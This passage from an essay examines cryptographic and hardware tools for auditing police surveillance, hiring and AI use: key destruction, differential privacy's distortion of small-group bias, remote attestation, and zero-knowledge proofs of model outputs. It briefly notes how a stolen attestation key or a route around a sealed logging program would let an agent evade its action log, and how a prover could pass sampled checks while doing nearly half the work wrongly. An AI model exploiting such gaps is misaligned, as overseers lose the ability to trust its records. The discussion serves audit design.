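Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, which lets an auditor read three entries without getting the other 97. But, as they acknowledge, deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. The batch key is itself calculated in a similar way from a master secret, so the same problem seems to arise one level up. Giving each entry an independent random key avoids this, but leaves many more keys to look after.

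Fresh random numbers also make repeated searches for one plate produce unrelated commitments, which hides stalking as effectively as Flock's redactions did. Adding a keyed code for each plate would fix this, as it would in Flock's logs. If the system replaced the key every month, outsiders could still link searches within a month, and destroying the old key would stop anyone from testing guesses against the codes made with it.

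The time of the search and the officer's number remain under every method. Whether destroying keys counts as erasure under the GDPR depends partly on how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person, so Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Counts with noise, and small groups

Deleting the content may leave only counts, and a published count of one false alert can still identify the person it was about.

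Differential privacy protects each person in the data by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where the publisher chooses the number ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, and the standard method puts a published count within 6 of the true one 95% of the time, if one person can change the count by at most 1.

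The amount of noise doesn't depend on group size, so it distorts results for small groups the most. In a hypothetical year, a force scans a million faces from a majority group and 20,000 from a minority, and the software wrongly flags the minority at three times the majority's rate.

| | Faces | False alerts | False alerts as published, 95% of the time | Rate a reader would calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
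| Majority | 1,000,000 | 100 | 94 to 106 | 0.94 to 1.06 per 10,000 |
| Minority | 20,000 | 6 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 6 per 10,000 |

The noise hardly changes the majority's rate. The minority's true rate is 3 per 10,000, but the published figure might suggest that the software never makes mistakes with them, or that it makes mistakes six times as often as with the majority. The noise therefore hides the bias in the group where an auditor would most want to find it.

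Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. If the force had added this much noise to the count of eight, it could easily have published any figure from 2 to 14.

An ε of 3 would usually keep the noise within 1, but it would raise the factor in the promise from 1.65 to about 20, which is weak protection. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, point out that institutions often have an incentive to choose useful results over privacy. A police force with an embarrassing gap between groups would have the opposite incentive, since more noise would hide the gap.

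Publishing more often means adding more noise to each table. Someone who passes the camera every month is in all twelve monthly tables, so by the simplest rule each needs twelve times as much noise as a single annual table to give him the same protection. A force could instead publish one total for several years. It could also give an independent auditor the exact counts in confidence and add noise only to the public version, which seems the better choice when counts are as small as those for false alerts.

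Differential privacy also doesn't verify that the original count is accurate. A force could leave out half its false alerts and still add correctly calibrated noise to the incorrect total.

### What sealed hardware can show about a deletion promise

Confidential computing could remove the force's control over the counting. A processor that supports it keeps part of its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read what a program is doing there. The processor can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement containing the fingerprint of the program it loaded. An auditor who has read the program's source code can work out the expected fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation.

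Suppose a police force ran its face-matching software this way. The auditor reads the code and confirms that it makes a template of each face, compares it with the watchlist, passes on any alert and erases the templates that don't produce one. On the day of a deployment, she checks the attestation. Without seeing any faces, she then has good evidence that the van was running this program and not a version that saves templates.

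The attestation shows the auditor only what happened to the data inside the sealed part of the processor. The camera feed may have gone to a recorder before it reached the processor. This would not break the rules in London, where the Metropolitan Police keeps its footage for up to 31 days. A second computer could also have been running different software on the same feed, and the first computer's attestation would not show this. Cameras could narrow this gap by encrypting their pictures so that only the sealed program could decrypt them, but the auditor would then have to trust the cameras.

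Nobody can prove deletion by examining data, because copying a file leaves no mark on the original. The nearest thing to a proof is to use sealed hardware that destroys the encryption key. A program inside the hardware creates the key, never releases it, and erases it after 30 days. An auditor who trusts the hardware then knows that nobody else ever had the key, so any encrypted copies elsewhere are unreadable. The program would also need a clock that the operator can't turn back and a defence against the operator restoring an earlier saved state of the machine.

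Attestation requires trusting the hardware, which is a serious condition. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves the trust to the chip vendor's master keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). This may still be an improvement, because a chip company has less reason than a police force to hide how the force treats passers-by. However, a single flaw in the company's chips could affect every system that relies on them.

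Tetali argues that these tools give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, and lists as an open problem the boundary between what a user must trust and what they needn't. Updates are another open problem, because each one changes the program's fingerprint. A supplier that updates weekly gives the auditor 52 versions a year to read, and an urgent security fix may have to go in before she has read it.

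Attestation can also cover how an AI was used. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes it for funding decisions. The proposal builds on earlier work that let outsiders verify which model someone had tested, under what conditions, and whether anyone had changed the results. Customers of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing or Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could in principle use attestation to check what the scanning program sends back to the provider.

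Secure hardware could also make logs more complete. If an agent can act only through a sealed program that records every action, skipping the log becomes much harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this design for their recorder but have not implemented it. They warn that a stolen attestation key or a route around the sealed program would still defeat it.

### Proving that a stated rule was applied

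Cryptography can remove some of the need to trust chips. A cryptographic commitment hides a piece of data and prevents whoever made the commitment from changing the data later. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An employer screening applications could publish a commitment to its scoring rule before the job opens. For each applicant, it would commit to her application and her score, and prove that applying the committed rule to the committed application gives the committed score. She could then check that the employer fixed its rule before seeing her application and used the same rule for everyone, without seeing the rule or anyone else's application. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through a similar case, in which a bank proves to an auditor that its credit scores came from the approved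 model without revealing the model.

The same tools suit secret investigations. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for court-ordered surveillance in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that those actions are consistent with one another. They also calculate totals jointly without revealing their own numbers. The public could then see how much surveillance there is without the people under investigation being alerted. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further and proposes public audits in which both the records and the rules stay secret, nobody can back-date an entry, and deletion is also accountable.

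If an employer makes a proof when it makes a decision, it can later delete the application and still show that it followed its rule. It can't make the proof after deleting the application, so it has to choose beforehand which decisions to cover.

The main objection to cryptographic proofs used to be the amount of computation they required. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called them computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). That was out of date by November. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that a model with 32 billion parameters had produced an exact text of 4,096 tokens. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost about 6.4 cents.

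At that price, an employer with 20,000 applicants a year could prove every score for about $1,300, if each application fits into 4,096 tokens. An AI company screening a million conversations of that length a day would pay $64,000 a day, so it would probably prove only a sample.

But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little of the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. That doesn't matter for a model anyone can download, but a proof can also reveal something about the text it covers, which puts applicants' privacy at risk. Each proof is also about 141 megabytes, so the employer would need 2.8 terabytes to store a year's worth, far more than the applications would need.

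Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model. Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token, and that a proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default it proves only the next token after the prompt. That covers very little of a long reply, but a screening model that answers "flag" or "pass" may need only one token.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary servers round their calculations slightly differently each time. The proof is meaningful only if the provider runs that version. In Solberg's main test, this version and the ordinary model agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. An employer that switched to the whole-number version would have to test for bias again.

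Song avoids this by checking a random sample of the calculations that the ordinary model actually made, allowing for rounding. This guarantee is weaker because, at the default setting, a provider could do just under half of the work wrongly and still pass. If that limit were lowered to a tenth of the work, each proof would take about 6.6 times the resources.

In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) also try to prove fairness directly. They calculate a fairness score from the model and from general statistics about two groups of people, such as census figures, which avoids having to prove thousands of individual decisions.

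| System | What the proof covers | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues | A fairness score for a model with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Sable, by Solberg | Every token of a text, for a model with 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | By default, one token from a model with 400.7 billion parameters | According to Song, 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server takes to read the prompt |
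| FlashProve-Next, by Song | A random sample of the work of a model with 0.6 billion parameters | About 450 seconds |

FairZK's score depends on the statistics that go into it. If the people who apply for a job differ from the census average, the proof will still be valid, but the score will describe the wrong people. The score mainly measures whether two groups get favourable results equally often, and an employer and a rejected applicant may well disagree about whether that is the right test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor confirm a stated result for a hidden model on a stated set of test texts, but it also leaves the choice of test open.

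### Missing fields, other copies and unfair rules

None of these techniques can recover a fact that nobody recorded. A hash chain around the log of Axon's report-writing software would not bring back the details that officers typed in, and a zero-knowledge proof can't show that a rule was followed if the log lacks the fields the rule depends on. Destroying encryption keys makes early choices about what to record matter even more, because afterwards even the organisation that collected the data can't read it.

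Neither cryptography nor secure hardware can prove that no other copy of the data exists. Running Discord's age check in secure hardware would not have revealed that its support contractor held identity documents. To find records like these, an auditor has to read contracts, interview staff and ask what happens when the automatic check fails.

Proving that an organisation followed its rule doesn't prove that the rule was fair. Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass a cryptographic audit on test data its maker has already seen and still do badly on new data. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues more broadly that the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so fixing constraints in advance can't guarantee that the results won't discriminate. She was replying to Joshua Kroll and others, who had argued that technical tools can do more for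 fairness than transparency can.

If an employer's screening rule deducts points for career breaks, a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the employer applied the same rule to every applicant. The rule would still count against women who had stopped work to raise children. To discover that, someone has to compare how men and women fared, then read enough of the rejected applications to see why.
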